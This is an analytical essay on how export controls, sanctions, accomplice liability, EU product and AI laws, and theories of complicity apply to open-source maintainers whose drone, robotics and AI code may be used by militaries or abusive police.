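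The exemption covers software and information, but not work that a maintainer does for somebody, even if all the code involved is public. Under the arms regulations, a "defense service" includes helping foreign persons with the design, development, modification or use of defense articles, meaning items on the Munitions List (eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*). It also includes training foreign forces, even informally. An American must get the State Department's approval before providing a defense service, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* applies this requirement even where all the information used "is in the public domain".

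Suppose an American developer spends two evenings on a video call helping a foreign company tune ArduPilot for a drone that drops grenades. ArduPilot is not a defense article, but the armed drone very probably is, so the developer may have provided a defense service, whether or not the company paid. There is no general exception for friendly countries. A volunteer who wants to give Ukraine's drone makers the same help also needs approval, although the government is more likely to grant it. The definition of a defense service covers help to foreign persons, so the same help to an American arms maker with no foreign staff on the call would not count.

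Commerce has a similar rule for help that no other department already controls. *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars Americans from giving "support" to military-intelligence users in China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and several other countries without a license, and applications face a presumption of denial. Support includes any contract, service or employment "you know may assist or benefit" such a user. The same section restricts help with missiles in certain countries, and Commerce's definition of missiles includes large long-range drones. The section's exclusion for published software applies only to its rules on chip factories and expressly does not limit the other rules. A maintainer who knowingly fixes a problem for a Chinese military-intelligence unit therefore cannot rely on the fix being public to avoid the license requirement.

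Two proposals from July 2024 would have made these rules much broader, but the versions in force in mid-2026 include neither change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) proposed extending the restriction from military intelligence to other military users. On the same day, the State Department (2024) proposed a new definition of defense service, meant to cover help that gives a foreign force a critical military or intelligence advantage.

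EU-level law covers less of this kind of help. Regulation 2021/821 applies to technical assistance, including advice and training, only when it relates to listed dual-use items and the provider knows of, or has been warned about, one of the Article 4 uses. It exempts the transfer of information in the public domain. National law may go further for weapons. Germany, for example, has its own rules on technical support for military purposes abroad. Embargoes also go further, and the EU's measures against Russia ban all technical assistance connected with military goods.

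The other gap is unreleased code. A test version that a maintainer emails to one company has not been "made available to the public", so it is an ordinary export. The maintainer has to find out whether it matches an entry on the control list, where it is going and who will use it. Some entries cover navigation and flight-control software for unmanned aircraft. Section 734.7 protects drafts that authors send to co-authors or reviewers and intend to publish, which should cover most exchanges among a project's own developers. An arms maker that wants the build early for its own product is not a co-author or reviewer. The maintainer can avoid the problem by publishing the build first and then sending the company a link.

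Security fixes raise the same issue, though less obviously. Projects often share details of a serious flaw with a few large users before everyone else, so that those users can prepare. Ku and Lasota advise projects to publish this information once a fix exists rather than leave it on a closed disclosure list.

### Sanctions and the Linux maintainers

Publication gives much less protection against sanctions than against export controls. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available* warns its researchers that they may need a license to send information to a sanctioned country even if it is exempt from export controls. US sanctions law has its own exemption for "informational materials", but OFAC does not apply it to work that is unfinished when the parties make their deal, and has never treated it as a general permit for software.

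OFAC's main tool is a list of people and companies whose property it has blocked. Americans may not provide services to anyone on the list or receive services from them, and the ban extends to companies at least half owned by listed parties. This is awkward for any project with contributors around the world, because open-source work is largely an exchange of unpaid services, such as reviewing a patch, explaining how to improve it or giving someone authority over part of the code.

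Sanctions led to the removal of Linux maintainers in October 2024. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux developers, submitted a change that removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the file that lists who is responsible for each part of the Linux kernel. His note cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change and would not repeat what the lawyers had told him. A few days later, another kernel developer, James Bottomley, explained that anyone whose employer was on OFAC's sanctions list, or was owned by a company on it, could not remain in the file.

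The removed maintainers lost their formal role and the routine cooperation that came with it. The code they had written stayed in the kernel, which they could still download, change and redistribute like everyone else. The project handled the removal badly, because its note named neither a law nor an employer, and many readers concluded that it was expelling people for being Russian. Sanctions apply to particular people or companies that are on a list or covered by a country-wide ban. A project in the same position should check the employer against the published lists, keep a copy of the result and tell the person why they are being removed.

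In guidance published in January 2025, the Linux Foundation warned developers above all about two-way exchange with listed parties, such as working with a contributor to improve a patch. Simply receiving an unsolicited patch is less of a worry. The distinction is sensible, but it rests on lawyers' caution, not a court ruling.

In August 2022 OFAC also sanctioned a piece of software, Tornado Cash, which hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments and which North Korean hackers had used. Its later guidance allowed Americans to copy, publish, discuss and teach with the program's open-source code. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that OFAC had no power to block the unchangeable parts of the program because they were not anyone's property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Whether developers are responsible for what others do with such a tool is a separate question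 of liability.

Hosting companies can also restrict access to a project before its maintainers make any decision. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions. It restored full service to developers in Iran only after obtaining a license from OFAC in January 2021.

### Whether gating or use restrictions cost a project the exemption

A project that objects to military use may want to check who downloads its code or forbid some uses in its license. Either step could weaken the export-control exemption for published code, because the Commerce, EU and Wassenaar rules all depend on whether the publisher has imposed "restrictions upon its further dissemination". No court has applied those words to a gated repository or a license with ethical terms, so maintainers can rely only on the text of the rules and commentary.

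The commentary is mostly unfavorable to gating. Ku and Lasota write that information is outside the public domain if people can get it only "after an individual decision" by whoever holds it. A request form that a maintainer approves or refuses case by case fits that description. The University of Washington asks whether a site has access controls, and Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* refers to "unrestricted public websites". On this reading, a project that screens out soldiers also turns its downloads into controlled exports.

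The US regulation supports the view that code can count as published even if users must register or pay for it. It accepts subscriptions that are "available without restriction to any individual who desires to obtain or purchase" the material, and subscribers normally give a name and pay. If the site automatically admits everyone who fills in the form, and they may then pass the code on, the project has a good argument that it has published the code. The argument fails if somebody decides who gets in, or if users must promise not to share it.

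For license terms, the main distinction is between restricting use and restricting sharing. A clause such as "you may not use this program in a weapon" leaves everyone free to copy the program and pass it on, so a maintainer can argue that dissemination is unrestricted. The encryption rule gives some support to this argument, because source code remains publicly available under it even if companies must agree to pay a fee before they sell products based on the code, which is a condition on use. A clause such as "you may not give this program to any military" explicitly restricts dissemination.

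Many licenses with ethical terms are in between. They ban certain uses and require anyone who passes the software on to include the same ban. An official could call this a restriction on dissemination. The maintainer could answer that the GPL also attaches conditions to passing code on, and that governments have treated GPL software as public for decades. The maintainer's argument seems stronger, but relying on it carries a risk that projects with ordinary open-source licenses don't take. The risk is greatest for software that would be on a control list if it were not public. For a program that no list covers, losing the exemption matters little until an end-use control applies.

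Gating can also create legal problems for maintainers, because many of these rules depend on what a maintainer knows, and collecting names and intended purposes gives them that knowledge. If a form shows that a downloader works for a Russian drone factory and the site lets them in anyway, the maintainers are in a worse position than if they had never asked.

### AI models

The United States has tried once to control the trained parameters, or weights, of general AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination. The threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The bureau's stated reasons were that such models could help with military planning, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks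 and mass surveillance. Models with public weights were exempt, since published weights, like published code, are outside the EAR. The rule also exempted closed models no more powerful than the best open-weight model, because controlling them would have achieved nothing.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, marks it as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Cremean's law review note describes US controls on AI software as narrow and aimed only at niche closed-weight systems, and attributes this partly to doubt that broader controls would work.

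The exemption covers weights only after the developer has released them. A government that wanted to stop an open-weight model would have to act before its release, when the exemption offers no protection.

No US rule singles out open weights. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban exports of AI technology to China, and critics thought its wording was broad enough to cover putting a model online. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead encouraged open-weight releases. A project that publishes weights should watch for changes to section 734.7, because a new exception there, like the one for gun files, could end the exemption for some models without a new law from Congress.

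### Five acts by one maintainer

Suppose an open-source drone autopilot uses only standard encryption and contains nothing written for weapons. An arms maker outside the United States and the EU is building an armed drone around it for the army of its own country, which is under no embargo. Another firm, which is on both the US and EU sanctions lists, sends the project a patch. The table shows how export controls and sanctions would apply to five acts if the project's maintainer were American and if the maintainer lived in the EU.

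| Act | US rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a commit | Published, so no export license | An export in principle, but the Software Note takes it off the list |
| Answers the arms maker's question on a public forum | Usually safe if the answer is general; an answer about the weapon may be a defense service | Usually free, as the information is public |
| Consults privately for the arms maker | Probably a defense service that needs State Department approval | Usually free under the EU regulation; national law on military assistance may require a permit |
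| Sends the arms maker an unreleased build | Controlled export; license depends on the software, country and user | Needs a permit if the software is on the list |
| Merges the sanctioned firm's patch | Risk of receiving a service from a blocked party | No clear ban on accepting code; paying the firm is forbidden |

Of the five acts, only the commit is nearly risk-free under both systems. The maintainer may know that the arms maker will fetch it, but the same commit goes to everyone, and the maintainer has done nothing specifically for the company.

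The content of the answer to the forum question matters more than where the maintainer posts it. Explaining what a documented setting does is ordinary support that any hobbyist could have asked for. Working out how the drone should compensate for the weight it loses when it drops a bomb is help with a weapon, and posting the reply publicly does not remove the need for approval. If the company were American, the defense-service rule would not apply.

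The private consultation and the unreleased build would be much more serious if the arms maker were Russian. An American would still need the State Department's approval to consult, and Commerce's rule on support would apply only to help that the arms regulations did not already cover. An EU resident would break the embargo by consulting. Either person would need a license to send the build, and neither government would be likely to grant one.

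The American maintainer should not discuss the patch with the firm, ask for changes or give its engineers any role in the project until a lawyer has looked at the case. The EU's asset freeze mainly forbids making money or other economic resources available to the listed firm, and accepting code from the firm does not obviously do that. If the firm is established in Russia, though, another EU measure bans providing it with IT consultancy, and a long, detailed code review might come close to that. Both maintainers could fix the fault themselves without using the firm's code.

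## Checking liability for what others do with the code

Courts are unlikely to hold a maintainer liable just because a stranger downloaded published code and hurt someone with it. Liability for the harm requires a connection between the maintainer and the harmful act, and publishing code for everyone is a weak one. The risk grows if the maintainer does more, such as advising a particular user or running a service that the user depends on. An export offense, by contrast, is complete when the export happens, whatever the recipient does next.

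For a maintainer to be liable, someone else must also have committed a wrong. Attacking enemy bombers in wartime does not normally violate the law of war, so in most countries prosecutors would have no crime that a maintainer could have assisted. Russian prosecutors may see Operation Spider's Web differently, which matters to any ArduPilot developer who travels to Russia. The legal risk to maintainers comes mostly from war crimes, such as deliberately bombing civilians, and other crimes, such as police torturing people their cameras identify.

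### What counts as aiding and abetting

US federal law punishes a person who "aids and abets" a crime in the same way as the person who commits it. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the helper must do something to further the crime and must intend to make it easier to commit. Knowledge of the crime alone is not enough, because the helper must take part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about", a 1938 formulation that courts still use.

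Liability for helping with a crime normally attaches to a specific crime. Someone accused of helping a whole category of crimes is liable only if the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable." Failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as help unless some other law required the person to act. Routine business that occasionally helps a criminal rarely counts either. For example, a shopkeeper who knows that a few customers will misuse the goods does not become their accomplice.

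The Court's example of a supplier that went too far is Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The justices upheld its conviction because it had joined "both mind and hand" with the doctor.

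Suppose a unit known to bomb markets uses ArduPilot. A maintainer who publishes the next release for everyone is in the shopkeeper's position, even if they have read about the unit in the news. A maintainer who spends a month helping that unit bomb more accurately is much closer to Direct Sales, because they are helping one user for a purpose they know.

### Social networks and gun makers

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued several social media companies under the Antiterrorism Act, which lets Americans injured by international terrorism sue anyone who aided the attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The plaintiffs alleged that the group's supporters recruited and raised money on the platforms, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of their content.

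All nine justices rejected the claim. The companies' relationship with the group was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as with a billion other users. Their recommendation algorithms matched some Islamic State content with users, but they handled all content that way. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court was "leery" of punishing mere inaction and would have required strong evidence of both assistance and guilty knowledge.

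This reasoning should protect open-source maintainers at least as well, because they can't recall copies of their code and usually don't know who has them, whereas Twitter could close an account.

The gun case is a closer comparison because the product was a weapon. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers in 2021 over guns that reached its drug cartels, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended the suit in June 2025. Each of Mexico's main allegations resembles something that a critic might say about a maintainer:

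- Mexico said the companies kept supplying dealers they knew to be selling to traffickers. The Court found this implausible, since the manufacturers sold to distributors and Mexico had not identified the dealers. It also doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on the same terms as everyone else could ever be enough. The equivalent for a maintainer is to keep publishing after learning about a harmful user.
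- Mexico said the companies should have controlled their distributors and dealers, for example by banning bulk sales. The Court replied that responsible manufacturers might well do this, but that failing to do it was not assistance. A project that declines to screen its downloads has a similar defense.
- Mexico said the companies designed and marketed guns for cartels, such as .50 caliber rifles and pistols with Spanish names. The Court answered that many law-abiding people bought them too. By the same logic, a terrain-following feature that crop sprayers need would not make its author an accomplice to an attack drone's operators. Code for detonating a warhead would be harder to defend this way, because it has few innocent users.

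Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the decision has limits even for gun makers. Mexico's basic complaint was negligence, meaning that the companies had not taken reasonable care. It had to allege aiding and abetting only because a 2005 law shields gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse. Software authors have no such shield, so even after the decision a victim could sue a maintainer for negligence without proving any intent to help with the misuse.

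That suit would still be difficult to win. The victim would have to show that the maintainer owed them a duty of care, and that publishing the code, not the attacker's decision to use it, was the legal cause of the injury. Courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for harm caused by another's deliberate crime. The liability disclaimer in open-source licenses would help less than maintainers may expect, because a person hit by a drone never accepted the license.

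### Where the protection is weaker

The more a supplier knows about a particular customer, the less *Taamneh* protects it. The Transnational Litigation Blog contrasts social networks, which run automatically, with banks. In 2021 a federal appeals court let Americans injured by Hezbollah rockets proceed with aiding-and-abetting claims against a Lebanese bank. That ruling came before *Taamneh*, but a court could still reasonably decide that banks know more about their customers than Twitter does. A maintainer who has answered one militia's questions for months is more like the bank than like Twitter.

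A much stricter law applies to helping terrorist organizations. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly give "material support", including training and expert advice, to a foreign group that the State Department has designated as terrorist. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this covers even support meant for peaceful and lawful activities, because such support frees the group's resources for violence and gives the group legitimacy. A maintainer who knowingly taught Hezbollah's engineers to set up an autopilot could be committing this crime even if the drones were for surveying farmland. The ruling concerned services performed in coordination with a group, so it should not apply to publishing the same code for everyone.

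Some courts outside the United States accept a lower standard than intent. The United Nations tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda convicted people who knew that their practical help would assist a crime, if the help had a substantial effect on it. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter and requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it turned into mustard gas. His case shows that a private supplier can go to prison for what an army does with its purchases, but it doesn't threaten people who publish general-purpose software, because he sold in bulk to one government that he knew used poison gas.

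### Cisco and China's surveillance system

The leading recent case on surveillance technology is against Cisco, the American network equipment company. The plaintiffs practice Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999. They allege that Cisco helped build the Golden Shield, a nationwide system that the authorities used to find, arrest and torture believers.

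Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out their allegations in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, and Cisco campaigned for the contract. Its brochures at Chinese trade shows advertised its services as useful in the crackdown on Falun Gong. Engineers working in the United States then designed software that analyzed patterns of internet use to identify individual believers. They kept expanding it and later added video surveillance that worked with face recognition. The judges had to assume all of this was true because the case never reached a trial.

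The plaintiffs still lost. On 23 June 2026 the Court decided, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners had used to bring human rights cases. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight justices agreed that this act covers people who subject someone to torture but not those who aid the torturers.

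Cisco won because the plaintiffs had no law to sue under, and the Court did not decide whether the company had helped the torturers. If the allegations are true, Cisco gave the police the special treatment and advice that the justices had found missing in *Taamneh*. The decision protects American maintainers from many suits by foreign victims, but it doesn't establish that building custom surveillance for an abusive police force is lawful.

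*Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes the door to such suits as "largely closed". Congress could reopen it with a new statute. The ruling does not affect criminal law or courts in other countries. In 2021, French investigating judges charged executives of Amesys, which had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, with complicity in torture.

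If a police force used an open-source face-recognition library without contacting its maintainers, the maintainers would be in a very different position from Cisco. They would be closer to Cisco's position if they took a contract to adapt the library to pick out members of a persecuted minority, even if they published the result under an open-source license.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Roman Storm's prosecution is the hardest case for developers who say they only wrote code. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency program that the Treasury kept under sanctions until 2025. In 2023 prosecutors in New York charged him with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

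Storm asked the court to dismiss the charges, partly on free-speech grounds. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused in September 2024. According to CoinDesk (2024), she held that she could not simply accept his claim that prosecutors had charged him "merely for writing code". She added that the jury would acquit him if it accepted that claim.

On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. The conviction was under the part of the statute that prohibits knowingly transmitting criminal funds, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), a summary by the DeFi Education Fund, a group that supports cryptocurrency developers.

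The judge has had Storm's motion for acquittal since September 2025 and has told the parties that the stability of the verdict was "very much in play". DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reported that if she grants the motion, prosecutors will have to decide whether to continue a case that their superiors at the Justice Department have scrutinized. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in late August that she had not yet ruled and had set the retrial for 26 April 2027 on the two undecided charges, which carry up to 40 years. Storm's lawyers have pointed the judge to a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music.

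The prosecutors' case depended on much more than publishing code. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, Storm and his partners paid for the infrastructure that kept Tornado Cash running, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profits. They knew that more than $1 billion in criminal money was passing through it, including hundreds of millions of dollars stolen from Ronin, a network for moving cryptocurrency. Storm kept running the service after the FBI publicly blamed North Korean hackers for that theft.

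The defense describes the same project as software that ran without its developers' involvement. Users kept control of their own money, and nobody could change or stop the core programs once they were on the blockchain. In his motion for acquittal, Storm argues that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Taamneh*.

Much depends on how far Storm was still running a business when the stolen money arrived. *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*, from Coin Center, which lobbies for cryptocurrency users, argues that Treasury guidance from 2019 had led developers to believe they needed no license unless they controlled customers' funds. That is a serious objection to the charge of running an unlicensed business, but a weaker one to the claim that Storm knowingly kept a service going for thieves.

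The conviction rests mostly on law specific to moving money. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that operators of services that move money should find out whether they need a license. No comparable license exists for publishing an object detector. A conviction for conspiracy to violate sanctions would matter more to other maintainers, because a robotics project can also have users on a sanctions list.

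Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) quotes the DeFi Education Fund's warning that the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others misuse. That goes too far, because the case also involved money, promotion and infrastructure. But the worry has some basis, since prosecutors listed creating Tornado Cash's core features among Storm's acts. The article also reports that members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect code developers from criminal prosecution.

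A Dutch court went further than the New York jury and convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. It sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed.

ArduPilot's developers do not operate the drones that run their firmware or collect a fee for each flight. A project would be more exposed to liability if it offered a hosted service, such as one where police upload photographs and receive matches from a face database. Its staff could see who was using the service, and they would be choosing to serve that customer each day they kept it running.

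### Three EU laws on products and AI

Three recent EU laws can impose duties on open-source projects whether or not an army uses the code. They deal mainly with security flaws, defective products and risky AI systems.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It does not cover developers who publish free software without making money from it, or people who only contribute code to somebody else's project. It places light duties on "open-source software stewards", organizations that give sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation fits this description well. Software in the Public Interest is a less certain case because it mainly holds money and property for projects. An individual maintainer cannot be a steward, because the definition covers only legal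 persons.

A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain flaws and incidents, but authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The article that extends reporting to stewards, as far as they take part in development, applies from 11 December 2027, along with most of the act. On a strict reading, a steward that is not also a manufacturer does not have to report until then.

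The act exempts products made exclusively for defense or national security, but a civilian autopilot does not become exempt because soldiers use it. If one army exploits a flaw in that autopilot to bring down another army's drones, a manufacturer with the same flaw in its civilian drones may have to report it. The purpose of reporting is to get the flaw fixed, so the manufacturer's opinion of either army makes no difference.

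**The new Product Liability Directive** (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, through the national laws of the member states. It treats software as a product. People injured by a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a drone company builds a volunteer project's autopilot into its product, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the autopilot.

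A project can lose this exclusion by selling its software. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A project that collects names to screen out soldiers should therefore get advice on whether doing so affects its exclusion.

A product is defective when it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A delivery drone that falls on a pedestrian because of an altitude error may be defective, but an armed drone that hits what its operator aimed at has worked as intended, so the directive is of little use to the people the drone injures.

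**The AI Act** (Regulation 2024/1689) does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever does the work. It also exempts open-source AI systems, except high-risk systems, those used for prohibited practices and those with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. Developers of open-weight general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

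Police surveillance is usually not a military or national security use, so the AI Act covers much of it. The act prohibits AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It allows police to use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, and classes many other identification systems as high-risk. The three laws come closest to regulating misuse here, but the main duties fall on the company that supplies the finished system and the agency that uses it, not on the maintainers of a general library inside it. An open-source license doesn't exempt a firm that markets a ready-made face-scraping program in the EU.

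In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, chiefly to delay its high-risk rules. The proposal left the military and open-source exemptions in place.

### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

No international treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

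These talks are between states, and their agreement creates no duty for a maintainer who publishes a target detector. Even a binding treaty would normally apply to individuals only through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to make the banned activities a crime for people under its jurisdiction. To see whether a future agreement affects them, maintainers can check the laws their own governments pass to carry it out.

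### Acts that change a maintainer's exposure

The table applies to maintainers who have complied with export controls and sanctions. The last two rows concern defects and security, and the others concern liability for what users do.

| Act | Effect on exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the same code for everyone | Very low | No special help for the wrongdoer |
| Continuing to publish after learning of a harmful user | Little change | Knowledge without intent is usually not enough |
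| Writing a feature that only a weapon needs | Raises it | Few innocent users to point to |
| Advertising the code for tracking a persecuted group | Raises it | Evidence of intent |
| Advising a unit known to attack civilians | Raises it sharply | Direct help to a known wrongdoer |
| Training a designated terrorist group | Raises it sharply | A crime even if the purpose is peaceful |
| Running a paid service that criminals are known to use | Raises it | Continuing help and profit, as prosecutors alleged against Storm |
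| Refusing private help to a known abuser | Lowers it | No direct assistance |
| Selling the software in the EU | Raises it for defects and security | The maintainer may become a manufacturer |
| Fixing and disclosing security flaws promptly | Lowers it | Fewer defects that can injure people |

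## Judging the moral responsibility

A maintainer can be safe from prosecution and still have helped someone do wrong. Some people also worry that refusing to help a country under attack would be wrong. Most of these arguments are about whether a particular use is wrong and how much responsibility a maintainer shares when a stranger uses the software wrongly.

### Neutrality, one's own acts and foreseeable harm

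After Operation Spider's Web, Amanda Brock, who leads the British open-source advocacy group OpenUK, told Hamill that the open-source community and its licenses "make no judgement on who uses the software or what for" and leave that to lawmakers and regulators. She accepted that Russia could use ArduPilot too. She compared trying to stop the use of open source because of the drone attacks to banning knives after a knife attack. Her position makes some sense as a division of labor, since a legislature, unlike a group of volunteers, can hear evidence and ban a use for everybody.

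The Free Software Foundation opposes even license terms that forbid torture, because it thinks nobody could enforce them. It also argues that developers have so many different scruples, about war or meat production for example, that users could not comply with them all. David Gray Widder, who studies how AI developers reason about ethics, summarizes these arguments in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022). Someone could accept both arguments against such license terms and still think that a maintainer who learns that a torturer uses the software ought to do something.

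In the same interview, Brock gave her own judgment, pointing out that Russia would have used the destroyed bombers to kill Ukrainians. Neutrality in her sense applies to what a community puts in its licenses, and it leaves members free to have opinions about a war.

Brian Gerkey, who ran Open Robotics, limited his organization's responsibility to its own conduct. ROSCon (2018), the ROS developers' conference, had scheduled a talk on ROS-Military and listed Open Robotics among that effort's supporters. Several forum users objected. Gerkey replied that he was quite sure weaponized robots running ROS existed somewhere, and that Open Robotics could not stop this and keep the software open source. "But we can and do choose not to build those robots or simulations ourselves," he wrote. The organization judged each proposed project by its likely application and the apparent intent of the people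 running it, and had declined many. He also defended taking military research money, which had helped start Open Robotics.

His answer satisfied some of the critics. Another participant said it missed the point, because ROS-Military serves one country's armed forces and anyone who supports it takes that country's side. This is a good objection, and it shows that Gerkey's position needs more detail. Supporting a military version of ROS involves an organization more directly than publishing code for everyone, though less directly than building a weapon. An organization that answers only for its own acts therefore still has to say which kinds of support count as its own acts.

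Supporters of the ethical source movement reject neutrality and want developers to have a say in how others use their work. LeadDev's *Software freedom vs human freedom* (2020) calls the belief that technology is value-neutral naive, and argues that technologists have "outsized leverage" over its use and a duty to consider how to apply it. The article borrows the idea of complicity from the United Nations Global Compact, which asks companies to make sure they play no part in human rights abuses. Its main example is Seth Vargo, who removed his code from the internet in 2019 after learning that a company using it worked for US immigration enforcement. He wrote of "a moral and ethical obligation" to keep the code from evil uses. Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO detectors, reached a similar conclusion about his research and gave it up.

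In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) make this view more precise by holding developers responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended them. If a villain has built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you are not to blame for the death, because you could not have foreseen it. But someone who throws a rock at a person's head is to blame even if they refuse to think about where it will land.

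Trusilo and Danks consider use in conflict foreseeable for almost all civilian AI. For example, they cite the defense software company Palantir, which demonstrated a battlefield assistant adapted from an open-source language model by the research group EleutherAI. They found no evidence that anyone had designed the model for that use. Developers can reduce or even remove their responsibility by taking precautions, such as testing what the system would let untrained people do, marking a model's weights to show its origin, and monitoring use.

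Those precautions suit a company that runs its model on its own servers. A volunteer project could test a new detector before releasing it, but it cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. If conflict use is foreseeable for nearly all AI, the principle cannot rely on foreseeability alone to distinguish a translation model from a tank detector. It must also consider how much each one contributes, and to what.

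### Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity

The most detailed account of complicity comes from Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. Their 2013 book grew out of the dilemmas of aid workers, who often cannot help the victims of a war without also helping the people fighting it. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), their précis of the book, defines complicity as "one person contributing to someone else's wrongdoing". Complicity therefore involves more than knowing about a wrong or forgiving it afterwards, but less than committing it jointly, which makes a person a co-principal.

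A blog post, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, applies the distinction to surveillance. A researcher who develops a better face-recognition algorithm contributes to harm others later do with it, and may or may not be to blame. Consultants are co-principals if they customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The plaintiffs in the Cisco case accused the company of much the same thing.

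To be complicit, a person must contribute voluntarily and must generally know both that the act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. They need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. According to passages that the blogger georgia15 reproduces from the book in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, it is sometimes enough that the person could and should have known, where "should" covers only what was possible to find out and worth the effort. This is a reasonable standard for maintainers. They should read a credible report about their own project when somebody sends it to them, but nobody can expect them to trace a million anonymous downloads.

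Past that threshold, blame comes in degrees. The blog post writes the relation as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how serious the principal wrong is. Responsibility combines voluntariness with the two kinds of knowledge. Because it multiplies both terms, someone who acts involuntarily, such as a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, bears no blame. A contributor who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame through the first term. The formula should not be read too literally, since nobody can measure badness on a scale, but it shows which facts matter and how they combine. It applies only when there is a wrong to contribute to, so maintainers are not complicit if the use of their software is justified.

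Contribution has several parts, the most important of which is centrality. This is the share of the ways the wrong could happen that would need the contribution, weighted by how likely each way is. Suppose an arms maker planning an unlawful attack has a 60 percent chance of building its drones on ArduPilot, a 30 percent chance of using PX4, and a 10 percent chance of using its own autopilot. ArduPilot's centrality is then 0.6 and PX4's is 0.3. Proximity also matters, because a contribution counts for less if other people still have many choices to make before any harm occurs. Irreversibility counts against the contributor, which is a problem for open-source maintainers because nobody can recall published code.

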